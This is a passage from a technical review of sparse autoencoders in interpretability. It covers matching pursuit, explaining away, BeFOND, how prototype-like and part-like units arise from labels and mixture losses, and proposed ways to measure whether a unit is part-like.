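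In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the same group tested this on synthetic data with a known hierarchy of 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of each input) merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size to keep general features separate from specific ones, preserved the hierarchy but distorted the relations between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the sibling relations, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active units.

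Results on a language model were less encouraging. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compares matching-pursuit, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 32,000 units and 300 million tokens of text. The matching-pursuit SAEs again had the best reconstruction. But they did worse on a collection of more than 140 sparse-probing data sets, which test whether one or a few units are enough to detect a labelled concept. They also took about a day to train, compared with roughly two hours for an ordinary SAE.

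They also did much worse on feature absorption, which is the opposite of what the synthetic hierarchy suggested. Absorption happens when a specific unit absorbs a general feature's direction, and the general unit doesn't activate on those cases. For instance, a unit for words that begin with "s" might not activate on "snake" because the unit for snakes already includes that information. Chanin, who calls the comparison informal, suggests that absorption improves reconstruction when the number of active units is limited, and that a stronger encoder is better at exploiting this. The synthetic test had 20 concepts arranged as the method assumes, so the Gemma result is probably the better guide to language models.

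### Removing the inhibition

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of explaining away, because a matching-pursuit SAE differs from a TopK SAE in other ways. Vafaii and colleagues ran a more direct test with BeFOND, a sparse coding model that has no encoder. Each unit has a probability of being on. The model starts with a guess at these probabilities and updates them all repeatedly. At each step, every unit inhibits the others in proportion to their overlap, much as in ISTA.

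The experiments used synthetic data with known features and varied how much the features overlapped by squeezing the same number of them into fewer dimensions. BeFOND recovered the true directions better than one-pass SAEs at every level of overlap, and its lead grew as the overlap increased. Removing the interactions between units made recovery worse, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more. Restoring only the inhibitory interactions reversed much of the drop. With only the excitatory ones, nearly the whole dictionary became active and recovery stayed poor. This is good evidence that inhibition itself improves the learned units, at least when the data are sums of independent directions.

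Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with other methods on Gemma 2 2B at several dictionary sizes. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 524,288 units. Probing accuracy is measured using a single unit per concept. RAVEL tests how well an intervention changes one attribute of something the model represents without changing its others.

| Method | Training tokens | Probing accuracy | RAVEL score |
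|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka SAE (one-pass) | 50 million | 0.774 | – |
| BatchTopK SAE (one-pass) | 50 million | – | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE (one-pass) | 8 billion | 0.7735 | 0.7555 |
| Mean-field model (iterative) | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND's advantage is small in probing, especially when the probe may use five units, and larger in RAVEL. There, BeFOND was better at changing the target attribute (0.800 against 0.719 for BatchTopK) and at preserving the others (0.854 against 0.776). It also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-pass SAEs barely improved.

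Like BeFOND, the mean-field model in the last row infers its activations over many steps, but it scored below the one-pass SAEs. It learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser, whereas BeFOND's learning rule compensates for rare features getting fewer updates, so that rare and common features can improve at similar rates. The gains on Gemma therefore can't all come from inhibition, and the experiment that removed inhibition used only synthetic data.

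### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the two. In their synthetic data, a few features out of a large set are active at a time, with random strengths, and a random matrix compresses them into fewer dimensions. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the set in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. A method that has learned true parts should still do the task in the test, since only the combinations are new.

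They compared several ways to get the activations, using FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, wherever a method called for a search on each input:

- **True dictionary with FISTA.** This shows how well the task can be done. Accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97 with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features.
- **Dictionary learned with FISTA.** There is no encoder, and training alternates between finding activations and improving the dictionary. With up to 500 features, this reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, against 0.83 for a linear classifier on the raw input. With 10,000 features, it recovered the true features badly.
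- **SAE.** Its activations gave no consistent advantage over the raw input at any size, and more training data didn't help.
- **SAE dictionary with FISTA.** This keeps the decoder vectors of the trained SAE and replaces only its encoder.

In the last and most important comparison, a proper search over the same dictionary did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features, even when it started from the SAE's own activations. If the encoder were the problem, the search should have fixed it. Many of the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions, and competition between units cannot correct that.

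The abstract that Barin-Pacela and colleagues published in the conference proceedings attributes the problem to the encoder, and reports that searching on each input substantially improved performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. The full text, updated after publication, instead attributes the problem to the dictionary and describes the experiments behind that conclusion. Vafaii and colleagues, who share an author with the study, cite it for this later conclusion. The difference may come partly from the measure used, because a classifier can become more accurate using activations that still match the true features poorly.

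Even if the dictionary is the bottleneck, the encoder may have caused the problem during training, when the activations determine which decoder vectors are updated and in what direction. If a rain unit is active on sprinkler mornings, those mornings also update its decoder vector, which drifts accordingly. Replacing the encoder after training would not undo this. This explanation would fit BeFOND's results on synthetic data, where inhibition was present throughout training. However, the mean-field model suggests that inhibition during training may not be sufficient.

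### Better inference on language models

Iterative inference improves reconstruction in other experiments on language models, but almost all their other findings conflict. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) replaced the encoder of trained dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that readjusts all the chosen activations after every step. He measured how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, with 1 meaning all of it. For a dictionary of 16,384 units in the 2,048 dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B, the score rose from 0.608 to 0.726. For ordinary SAEs with 240 or 816 units, it rose by no more than 0.007.

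We would expect that pattern if overlap causes the gap, because 2,048 dimensions can hold a few hundred nearly orthogonal units but not 16,384. But the large dictionary was also unusual because its decoder vectors had only seven non-zero entries each, and its encoder, which had to reuse those vectors, couldn't learn to cancel interference. The gap may be smaller in an ordinary SAE of the same size. The search was more than a hundred times slower, at 13,000 tokens a second against 1.8 million.

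Better reconstruction does not reliably make units more useful. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026), as summarised by Vafaii and colleagues, reports mixed results. Adding ISTA steps to a BatchTopK SAE improved its reconstruction but hardly changed its probing scores. Removing the encoder from a TopK SAE on Gemma worsened feature splitting, so that one concept was spread over more units. Removing it from an SAE on Pythia, a family of small language models, left more units permanently silent. In other tests on Pythia, iterative inference made units more selective and interventions generally more effective.

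Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their encoder-free method on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 units and eight text classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. It beat the SAE on all eight tasks, but by only 1.2 points on average, and these tasks don't involve new combinations of concepts. No public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations, so the failure they found in synthetic data remains untested in real models.

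### Duplicates, parts and composites

One clear benefit of explaining away for part-likeness is that it removes duplicate explanations. In the sprinkler example, the one-pass encoder activates two units even though one of them accounts for the whole input. Anyone who counts how often units are active together would mistake this for evidence that the input combines two parts. With explaining away, two overlapping units are both active only if each explains something the other doesn't.

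Explaining away does not favour parts over composites, though. If the dictionary contains the orthogonal parts p and q from the earlier arithmetic as well as their composite, c = (p + q)/√2, and the input is p + q, the composite explains away its parts. When only the two part units are active, each settles at 1 − λ. This leaves the composite with evidence of √2 λ, which is more than λ, so it becomes active and starts to inhibit the parts. The composite settles at √2 − λ and leaves each part with evidence of only λ/√2, which is too little to stay active.

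When p appears alone, its unit is active and the composite is inactive. When p appears with q, p's unit is inactive even though p is still present. A part-like unit should recur across different wholes, but competition between the units prevents that here. If p is a general feature and q a more specific one, this is feature absorption, which fits Chanin's finding that matching pursuit makes absorption worse. Matching pursuit produces the same result in one step when p and q appear together, because the composite has the highest score and leaves nothing to explain.

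If the dictionary contains only p and q, which don't overlap, there is nothing to explain away. Training therefore settles the choice between parts and composites, because it determines which decoder vectors exist before the units compete. Explaining away only selects the lowest-loss combination of those vectors.

Explaining away works just as well on a dictionary of whole examples. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from a language model's own activations instead of training one in the usual way. It adds a sampled activation to the dictionary whenever matching pursuit reconstructs that activation too poorly. Every decoder vector is then an entire input, and matching pursuit can still combine these vectors.

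Units can also represent pieces that are too small. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) observe that SAEs on vision models often split one concept among several units, so that different units cover neighbouring patches of the same lawn or ceiling. With a fixed number of active units, fragments of a concept may reconstruct the activations better than the whole concept does. Competition within a patch can't correct this, because the loss treats each patch separately and wouldn't change if the patches were shuffled. When Mencattini and colleagues added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share units, recovery of the true concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

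On MNIST, explaining away produced both parts and prototypes in the same dictionary. The units that Costa and colleagues' matching-pursuit SAE used most often look like pen strokes, as in their TopK SAE, but the units with the highest average activation look like clean, idealised digits. The encoder tends to start with one of these prototypes, which accounts for most of the image, then subtracts it and uses strokes to correct what remains. Rolfe and LeCun's recurrent network, which learned its own inhibition matrix instead of deriving it from the decoder vectors, developed a similar split between prototypes and parts.

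## Where do prototype-like units come from?

Rolfe and LeCun first trained their network to reconstruct digits, and it learned to build them from pen strokes. Whole-digit prototypes appeared only after they began training it to recognise the digits as well. Their study, which was the first to separate the two kinds of unit, therefore suggests that prototypes come from labels. Labels can't be the only source, because the ReLU SAE that Costa and colleagues trained learned whole digits without them. Prototypes may also arise when units compete to account for the whole input instead of dividing it up.

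### Training in two stages

For each image, Rolfe and LeCun's network updates the activations of its 400 units 11 times, starting from zero:

z ← max(0, Ex + Sz − b)

E is the encoder matrix, b is a list of thresholds, and S is a 400 × 400 matrix through which the units excite or inhibit one another. S has no effect on the first update because every activation is still zero. This is the ISTA update for one particular choice of E, S and b. But the network learns E, S and the decoder vectors separately, so its update can differ from ISTA's where that lowers the loss.

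The first stage of training used no labels. The loss was half the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, both computed from the final activations. In the second stage, Rolfe and LeCun kept this loss and added a classifier, which scales the final activations to length one and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a score for each of the ten digits. If s₀ to s₉ are the scores and y is the correct digit, the added loss is

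−s_y + log(exp(s₀) + … + exp(s₉))

which is small when the correct digit has by far the highest score.

*Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025) also starts training with reconstruction alone, then gradually raises the weight of the label terms. The paper's reason is that introducing labels too early can make the activations align too closely with the training labels and lose structure that would generalise.

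### What changed after the labels

Under ISTA, each unit's encoder vector is parallel to its decoder vector, so Rolfe and LeCun used the angle between them to measure how far a unit had departed from sparse coding. After the first stage, the angle was small for every unit, and the connections between units were weak. The decoder vectors were local strokes that weren't specific to any digit, and each reconstruction was the sum of many small contributions of similar size.

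After the second stage, most units still formed a dense cluster with small angles, but a tail of units now extended from it, with larger angles and stronger connections both from other units and to the classifier. The decoder vectors in the tail mostly looked like whole digits. There were many for each digit, and they were sharper than that digit's average image.

To compare the extremes, Rolfe and LeCun classified units with an angle below 0.5 radians (about 29°) as part-units and those above 0.7 radians (about 40°) as categorical-units. The angles form a continuum and these thresholds are heuristic, so there is no particular reason to expect them to work for another network.

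Even in this network, a large angle did not always indicate a whole-digit template. Some units with a strong influence on the classifier represented a global change to a digit, such as a rotation. The most prototypical unit for each digit had a large angle, but not necessarily the largest.

The two groups also behaved differently as the activations developed. Part-units usually responded to the image on the first update. Their incoming connections, including those from categorical-units, were close to what ISTA prescribes, so the part-units reconstructed whatever the prototypes left unexplained.

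Categorical-units were more likely to become active on the second update, after the part-units had responded. Part-units tended to excite the categorical-units whose decoder vectors were parallel to their own and inhibit those whose decoder vectors were orthogonal, whereas under ISTA's rule, inhibition is proportional to overlap. A categorical-unit could thus collect evidence from many strokes that were not perfectly aligned with its template. Each categorical-unit also inhibited most of the others, and an active one contributed much more to the reconstruction than any single part-unit.

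Rolfe and LeCun tried networks with 2, 6, 11 and 21 updates, and the units split into two groups regardless of the number. With two updates, the units can influence one another only once, so prototypes don't depend on a long exchange between units. More updates did improve classification:

| Hidden units | Test error with 2 updates | Test error with 11 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.21% |
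| 400 | 1.32% | 1.08% |

For the larger network, the difference is 24 of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. These error rates are for the whole network, so they don't measure how much the prototypes contributed. Supervised dictionary learning, an earlier method that also used labels, had a similar error rate of 1.05%.

### Why labels might produce templates

Prototype-like units may arise because the network is trained on both a classification loss and a reconstruction loss. A horizontal bar is weak evidence about which digit is in an image, since it could belong to a 5 or a 7. A unit that is active only on 7s would help the classifier more. But the decoder uses the same activations as the classifier, so this unit also contributes to the reconstruction whenever it is active. The decoder vector that most reduces the error across many different 7s is roughly what those 7s have in common.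 Part-units can then correct the differences.

Scaling the activations to length one probably adds to the effect. When one activation is much larger than the rest, it dominates the scaled list, and small corrections to the drawing barely change the classifier's scores. A network with a single unit per digit would presumably learn a blurred average of each digit. With many units per digit, each can represent one style of handwriting, which fits the sharp templates that Rolfe and LeCun found.

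They did not test this explanation separately. Their main evidence that labels matter comes from comparing the same network before and after the second stage, but the network also received more training during that stage. Labels are still the most likely cause, because the classification loss was the main change in that stage and the new units had strong connections to the classifier.

It is harder to say when labels are necessary. Rolfe and LeCun's first stage and Costa and colleagues' ReLU SAE both combined an L1 penalty with non-negative activations, yet the first stage learned strokes while the SAE learned whole digits. The SAE also had 1,000 units instead of 400 and a one-pass encoder, and its penalty may have differed in strength. A strong penalty favors composites in wide dictionaries, so the lack of prototypes before labels were introduced may be specific to Rolfe and LeCun's settings.

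The ReLU SAE's prototypes also worked less well on unusual images, because the SAE had few stroke features to correct them with. Costa and colleagues show a zero with an extra pen stroke inside it. The ReLU SAE reconstructed the zero but missed the inner stroke, whereas the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs built both from stroke features.

### Prototypes and deformations

Rolfe and LeCun interpret their two kinds of unit geometrically. Images of 3s fill only a small, curved region, which they call a manifold, in the space of all possible images. Two 3s in different handwriting may share so little ink that, pixel by pixel, one is further from the other than from the 8 you get by closing its loops. But you can bend one 3 into the other through a short series of images that all look like 3s, while turning a 3 into an 8 takes a much longer path along the manifold.

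On this reading, a prototype is a point on the manifold, and the part-units are directions for moving away from it along the manifold. In Rolfe and LeCun's reconstructions, the same prototype is the starting point for digits in very different handwriting. As the network adds part-units to it one by one, every intermediate image remains recognisable as the right digit.

They argue that this also helps with classification. Before the second stage, the first seven strokes the network used to draw a 6 could equally well have drawn a 5. If the network starts with a prototype of a 6, it has to break the bottom loop to make a 5. The part-units that break the loop have negative connections to the 6 prototype, so they tend to switch it off. A part-unit can therefore be available to modify one prototype but not another.

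The part-units are not quite parts in the usual sense, because the entries of a part-unit's decoder vector average to about zero, so the unit adds ink in one place and removes a similar amount elsewhere. The prototypes' decoder vectors, by contrast, are mostly positive, as expected for images made of ink on an empty background.

For example, take a row of four pixels and a prototype (0, 1, 0, 0), with ink in the second pixel. If the ink in the input is one pixel further right, a part-unit with the decoder vector (0, −1, 1, 0)/√2 and an activation of √2 corrects the prototype exactly:

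(0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, −1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1, 0)

A unit with both positive and negative pixels can add ink in one place and remove the same amount from another. Such a unit can still be part-like, but it represents a change to a stroke, such as a shift to the right. Naming it after its positive pixels alone would miss half of what it does. Lee and Seung's non-negative parts can't represent such a change because they can only add ink.

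### Competing for the whole input

Mixture models produce prototypes without labels. They assume that each input came from one of several components, but not which one. Treat each unit as a component, and let δⱼ be its distance from the input, so that a small δⱼ means a good match. The loss is

L = −log(exp(−δ₁) + … + exp(−δₘ))

This is a log-sum-exp loss, and it is low when at least one unit is close to the input. The responsibility of unit j is its share of the sum:

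rⱼ = exp(−δⱼ) / (exp(−δ₁) + … + exp(−δₘ))

If exp(−δⱼ) is proportional to the likelihood of the input under component j, and all components are equally common, then rⱼ is the probability that unit j generated this input. The responsibilities sum to one, so a unit's share can increase only if the combined share of the others decreases.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each distance turns out to be exactly that unit's responsibility. To see why, call the sum Z, so that L = −log Z. By the chain rule,

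∂L/∂δⱼ = −(1/Z) ∂Z/∂δⱼ

Only one term of Z contains δⱼ, and its derivative is −exp(−δⱼ). The two minus signs cancel:

∂L/∂δⱼ = exp(−δⱼ)/Z = rⱼ

For instance, if three units have distances of 1, 2 and 4, their responsibilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Increasing the first distance by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.007, which is 70.5% of the increase in distance.

*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) connects this result to expectation-maximisation (EM), the classical way to fit a mixture model. EM alternates between calculating each component's responsibility for each input and moving each component towards the inputs it is responsible for. With a log-sum-exp loss, ordinary gradient descent does both at once, because the responsibilities are already in the gradient. Oursland acknowledges that the identity is a special case of Fisher's identity,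 a classical result in statistics, but argues that recognising it in standard neural network losses is new.

The identity alone doesn't explain why the units become templates. That also depends on how each unit measures distance. Suppose that unit j stores a point μⱼ and that δⱼ = ½‖x − μⱼ‖². A gradient step with step size η is then

μⱼ ← μⱼ + ηrⱼ(x − μⱼ)

Each unit moves towards the whole input, in proportion to its responsibility for that input. Over many inputs, it settles at their average, weighted by its responsibility for each. A unit responsible mainly for one style of 7 becomes a typical 7 in that style.

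Compare this with the step for a decoder vector in an SAE, using half the squared error as the loss:

dᵢ ← dᵢ + ηzᵢ(x − x̂)

Training updates each SAE decoder vector according to what all the active units together have left unexplained, so two units can share an input by accounting for different pieces of it. In a mixture, nothing subtracts one unit's contribution before the other learns, so two units that share an input both move towards the whole of it. A mixture therefore naturally produces prototypes, whereas an SAE can learn either prototypes or parts.

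Training with labels also involves this kind of competition. Rolfe and LeCun's classification loss also uses a log-sum-exp, where each digit's distance is the negative of its score. The gradient with respect to these distances is 1 − r_y for the correct digit and −rⱼ for each wrong digit j. A gradient step therefore lowers the correct digit's distance and raises the others, most of all for the wrong digits with the largest responsibility. In Oursland's terms, the label clamps the correct digit's responsibility to one. Here the ten digits compete, and their competition affects the 400 hidden units only through the classifier.

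### A sparse autoencoder without a decoder

A later paper, *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026), tested the mixture route on MNIST. Its model has 64 units and no decoder, reconstruction loss or sparsity penalty. Each unit j computes the distance δⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ is its encoder vector.

The log-sum-exp loss has a useless solution here, because the network can set every distance to zero on every input. Ordinary Gaussian mixtures include a term for the volume of each component, which rules out a similar collapse. Oursland replaced it with two penalties. One becomes very large if a unit's distance hardly varies between images, and the other penalizes correlations between units. Training with different combinations of terms gave these results:

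| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy | Entropy of responsibilities | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp only | 64 | – | 4.16 | 64 |
| Log-sum-exp, variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 | 43 |
| Log-sum-exp, variance, decorrelation | 0 | 29 | 3.85 | 47 |
| Variance, decorrelation | 0 | 28 | 1.99 | 7 |

A unit is dead if its distance barely changes between images, and redundancy measures the correlation between units. Entropy measures how evenly the units share responsibility for an image. The last column gives the number of equally responsible units that would produce the same entropy. With the log-sum-exp loss alone, all 64 units were dead and shared responsibility for every image equally, as the theory predicts.

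With all three terms, the encoder vectors looked like digits, including round 0s, upright and slanted 1s, and looped and angular 2s. Oursland trained linear classifiers on this model's activations and on those of a standard SAE with 64 units. Accuracy was 93.4% with the new model and 90.3% with the SAE. The new model also had fewer active units per image, about 17 compared with the SAE's 32.

The accuracy comparison is weak evidence because the SAE was a poor baseline. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92%, so this SAE made the digits harder to recognise. Half of its units were active on an average image, and Oursland did not tune its sparsity penalty. More than a decade earlier, Makhzani and Frey's TopK autoencoder had done far better, though it was much wider. In both studies, accuracy is also only indirect evidence about whether the units are strokes or templates.

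The weight images have a different problem. Oursland compares only the encoder vectors of the two models and finds digits in one and mostly noise in the other. But an SAE's encoder vectors only have to produce activations that its decoder can use, and Oursland notes that the structure of a standard SAE is in its decoder. The comparison therefore leaves out the decoder vectors, which are the most likely to show strokes or digits. Rolfe and LeCun identified their prototypes by their decoder vectors, and those units' encoder vectors pointed in quite different directions.

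In both studies, people judged by eye what the units looked like, using a single data set of small, centred digits. This is reasonable for clear templates, but it doesn't measure how many units are prototype-like or how much of each image they explain. Oursland's model has no trained decoder, so how much its units explain can't be measured in the usual way. Reconstructing the images with its encoder vectors gave a mean squared error of 0.143, compared with 0.026 for the SAE.

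### Did competition make the templates?

Oursland's numbers also cast doubt on the explanation that the units became templates by competing for inputs. With all three terms, responsibility was spread as if 47 units had equal shares. On an average image, 17 of the 64 units were active and 47 were inactive. An inactive unit has a distance of zero, which counts as a perfect match in this model. A typical image therefore seems to have had about 47 equally good matches rather than a single winner, and the 17 active units matched it badly.

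If so, the log-sum-exp term gave the units little gradient by the end of training, because the ReLU blocks the gradient for units below zero and the units above zero had almost no responsibility. The size of the loss also suggests that this term contributed little. The term can never fall below −ln 64, or about −4.2, but the total loss reached about −999. Nearly all of that must come from the variance penalty, which the network can keep lowering by making its weights larger.

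This could explain a result that Oursland leaves unexplained. At the highest learning rate, the Adam optimiser reached a much lower loss than plain gradient descent (−1,420 against −967), but a linear classifier did no better with the features learned with Adam (93.1% against 93.5%). Larger weights would lower the loss without making the features more informative.

The log-sum-exp term did have some effect, since removing it made the entropy much lower. When every unit is far from an image, this term is large, so it pushes at least one distance towards zero. But Oursland displays the encoder vectors only for the full model and the standard SAE. The variance and decorrelation penalties might produce digit templates on their own. Comparing the weights with and without the log-sum-exp term would help to settle this. The argument that mixtures favour prototypes still holds for units that store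 a point and measure their distance from it. Oursland's units measure distance from a flat boundary instead, so many units can match the same image perfectly.

### Prototypes in learned representations

Oursland did not test activations from a language model, and Rolfe and LeCun worked only with pixels. More recent methods have applied both approaches to learned representations. *ClasSAE* (2026) uses class labels to train an SAE on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The SAE learns a table of affinities between units and classes and uses it to help select units for each image. The table closely matched a separate estimate from images outside the training set, so labels can shape the units of a modern SAE as well as those of a small digit network. But a class-specific unit need not be a prototype. For example, a unit for dog snouts would help identify dogs but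 account for only a small part of the image.

SpaDE, an SAE trained without labels in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), is a closer counterpart to the competition route. Each unit's encoder vector is a point in the input space, and the unit's activation depends on the squared distance between that point and the input. A function called sparsemax turns the distances into activations that sum to one, much like responsibilities, but distant units get exactly zero. For example, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 with a scaling factor of ½ give activations of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An additional penalty pulls active units' points towards the input. Unlike Oursland's model, SpaDE keeps a decoder and a reconstruction loss.

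Hindupur and colleagues trained SpaDE with 200 units on activations from the vision model DINOv2, using images from ten classes. For a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps, the best unit identified the class perfectly. Other units responded to parts of objects, such as fish fins, dog snouts and church windows.

A unit can be a prototype of an image patch and also correspond to a part of an object, because most of the inputs were activations for small patches. A typical patch of a fish, for example, may show only its fin. Hindupur and colleagues warn that too much sparsity may cause SpaDE's units to represent special cases instead of general concepts.

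Prototypes have a more basic limitation when an input combines several concepts. Suppose a language model represents a time as the sum of one vector for the day of the week and another for the hour. As with the left and right parts earlier, a dictionary of prototypes needs a unit for every combination of day and hour, and none of these units represents Monday alone.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this, assuming that the concepts occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each prototype lies close to some actual combination. In the example, every prototype contains an hour vector as well as a day vector, so its distance from any pure day vector is at least the length of the shortest hour vector, minus a small allowance for the approximation. Averaging prototypes doesn't remove the problem, because a mixture of Monday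 morning and Thursday evening blends both the days and the hours.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained several designs on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the ordinary SAEs explained between 84% and 96%. SpaDE's lower figure is what one would expect if activations combine many concepts and prototypes have to cover the combinations one by one, but it doesn't show that the proof's assumptions hold inside the model.

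Adding deformations to each prototype should help. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) does this for language models with a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical method that divides the activation space into regions. Each region has a centre and its own small set of directions that describe how activations vary around it. This resembles Rolfe and LeCun's prototypes and deformations, except that their part-units could modify many prototypes. Each direction here belongs to a single region, so it can't recur across different wholes as a part-like unit does. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, a mixture of this kind explained only about 55% of the variance.

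## How can a unit be measured as part-like or prototype-like?

Most of the evidence on parts and templates so far comes from people looking at decoder vectors, which works only for pixel inputs and small numbers of units. Several measurements could replace visual inspection, but they often disagree, and one of the most natural ones also works only for pixel inputs.

To compare them, imagine three units of an SAE trained on MNIST, each with a decoder vector of length one:

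- **Bar.** A horizontal pen stroke made of 16 equally bright pixels.
- **Template.** A typical 7 made of 150 equally bright pixels.
- **Tilt.** A slight rotation of that 7, which adds ink at 50 pixels and removes the same amount from 50 others. Rolfe and LeCun found units of this kind alongside their digit prototypes.

The test image is a 7 in someone else's handwriting. It also has 150 equally bright pixels, 120 of which it shares with the template. The tilt adds ink at the 30 pixels that only the image has and removes it from the 30 that only the template has. The tilt's other 40 pixels make the match to this image worse, because they add ink at 20 pixels that are empty in both and remove it from 20 that are inked in both.

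### Sparseness of the decoder vector

A stroke touches few pixels and a whole digit touches many, so one could simply measure how sparse the decoder vector is. The sparseness measure that Hoyer used in his experiments on faces is, for a vector d of n numbers,

sparseness(d) = (√n − (|d₁| + … + |dₙ|) / √(d₁² + … + dₙ²)) / (√n − 1)

If k entries have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the square root of the sum of squares is √k. For MNIST, n is 784 and √n is 28. The bar has a ratio of 4 and scores (28 − 4)/27, or about 0.89. The template has a ratio of 12.25 and scores (28 − 12.25)/27, or about 0.58. The tilt has 100 nonzero pixels, and because the formula ignores their signs, its ratio is 10 and its score is about 0.67.

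This measure fails in several ways even on pixels. It ignores where the pixels are, so 16 specks scattered over the image score the same as the bar. A template for a thinly drawn 1 might have only 40 pixels, and would score 0.80. Faint noise can also lower the score a lot. If each of the other 768 pixels in the bar's decoder vector has a weight of 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the weight of a bar pixel, the score drops from 0.89 to 0.62. That lower score would suggest a template, even though the picture would look almost the same.

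### Share of the reconstruction

A prototype-like unit should explain most of an input alone. Let r = x̂ − b be what all the active units together contribute to the reconstruction. The share of unit i is then

shareᵢ = zᵢ(dᵢ·r) / ‖r‖²

The shares of all units add up to one, although a unit that mostly cancels others can have a negative share. When the template and the tilt reconstruct the test image as closely as possible, with no sparsity penalty, their activations are 12.2 and 6, and their shares are 95% and 5%. In an SAE that builds the same image from separate strokes of 16 pixels each, the bar's share is 11%.

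Another option is to remove the unit and measure how much the reconstruction error rises, but this can give a very different answer when decoder vectors overlap. Removing the tilt raises the error from 16% to 40% of the image's squared length, so the tilt looks far more important by this measure than by its 5% share.

A unit's share on a single image can also be misleading. A unit for the downstroke of a 7 can serve as a whole 1, and its share on that image is close to 100%. Its share is much lower on other digits, which shows that it is a part, so the measure needs the whole distribution over images. Rolfe and LeCun averaged each unit's activation over the images on which it was active, which hides this variation.

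### Classes and companions

A part should recur in different wholes. Where the data have labels, one can calculate the fraction p_c of a unit's total activation that falls on each class c, and convert the entropy of these fractions into an effective number of classes:

exp(−Σ p_c ln p_c)

A unit that is active only on 7s scores 1, and one that is equally active on all ten digits scores 10. If the bar unit is equally active on 5s and 7s and inactive on the other digits, it scores 2.

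The class score alone can't show whether a unit detects a part. Some parts belong to only one class, like the tail of a Q, so a unit that detects one can have a low score. A unit can also have a high score without detecting a part. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes a classifier that has to detect whether an image contains a sun or a dog. It could use a single unit that is active on both, and that unit would have the same class score as the bar.

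The number of units active at the same time seems to be a more direct sign of combination. A plain count is useless for a TopK SAE, where it is always K. An effective number works better:

(Σzⱼ)² / Σzⱼ²

The squared sum of the activations divided by the sum of their squares is 10 for ten equal activations, and 3.6 for one activation of 9 and nine of 1. On the test image, it is 1.8 for the template and the tilt together, and 9.4 for the separate strokes.

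But this number describes the image, so every unit active on the image gets the same value, and the tilt scores 1.8 just as the template does. Averaging over many images separates two units only if they are active on different images. In a dictionary where strokes correct templates, the strokes would seem to be active with as few other units as the templates they correct. The variety of the units active alongside a given unit is more informative, since a part that combines freely should appear with many different sets of other units.

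Such counts also depend heavily on the rule for calling a unit active. *PIP-Net* (2023), which introduces an image classifier built from learned parts, reports about 12 active units per bird photograph. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, report 68 for the same design. The original count uses a fixed cut-off and includes only units that affect the classification, while Schlinge and colleagues count every unit that scores more than a tenth of the highest score on the image. They also trained the network differently, so the counting rules may not explain the whole gap.

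### Adding a component and removing the rest

Suppose we add each unit to the reconstruction of a 3, where it was inactive. The bar unit adds a bar and leaves the 3 intact. The template unit puts a whole 7 on top of the 3. The tilt unit adds and removes ink where the strokes of a 7 would have been. This doesn't tilt the 3, because the pixels that change when a digit rotates depend on the digit.

This test is less informative than it seems. Because the decoder is linear, raising zᵢ by α adds αdᵢ to the reconstruction for every input, so the outcome depends only on the decoder vector and the picture it is added to.

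Adding αdᵢ to the input and running the encoder again is more informative. Ideally, zᵢ rises by about α and the other activations stay the same. This can fail even when the decoder vector is a perfect part. For example, with the earlier parts p and q and their composite, adding p to an input that contains q can silence q's unit through explaining away. With real networks, one can also pass the changed activations to later layers and check whether only the intended property of the output changes. The RAVEL scores that Vafaii and colleagues reported come from this kind of test.

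The reverse test keeps the component and changes everything else. *ProtoQuant* (2026) measures how much a unit's score falls when the pixels outside its highlighted region change. A large fall means a supposedly local part depends on the rest of the image. This test separates the part from the template in the imagined units. If each unit's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, erasing everything from the test image except the bar leaves the bar unit's score at 4 but lowers the template's from 9.8 to 1.3.

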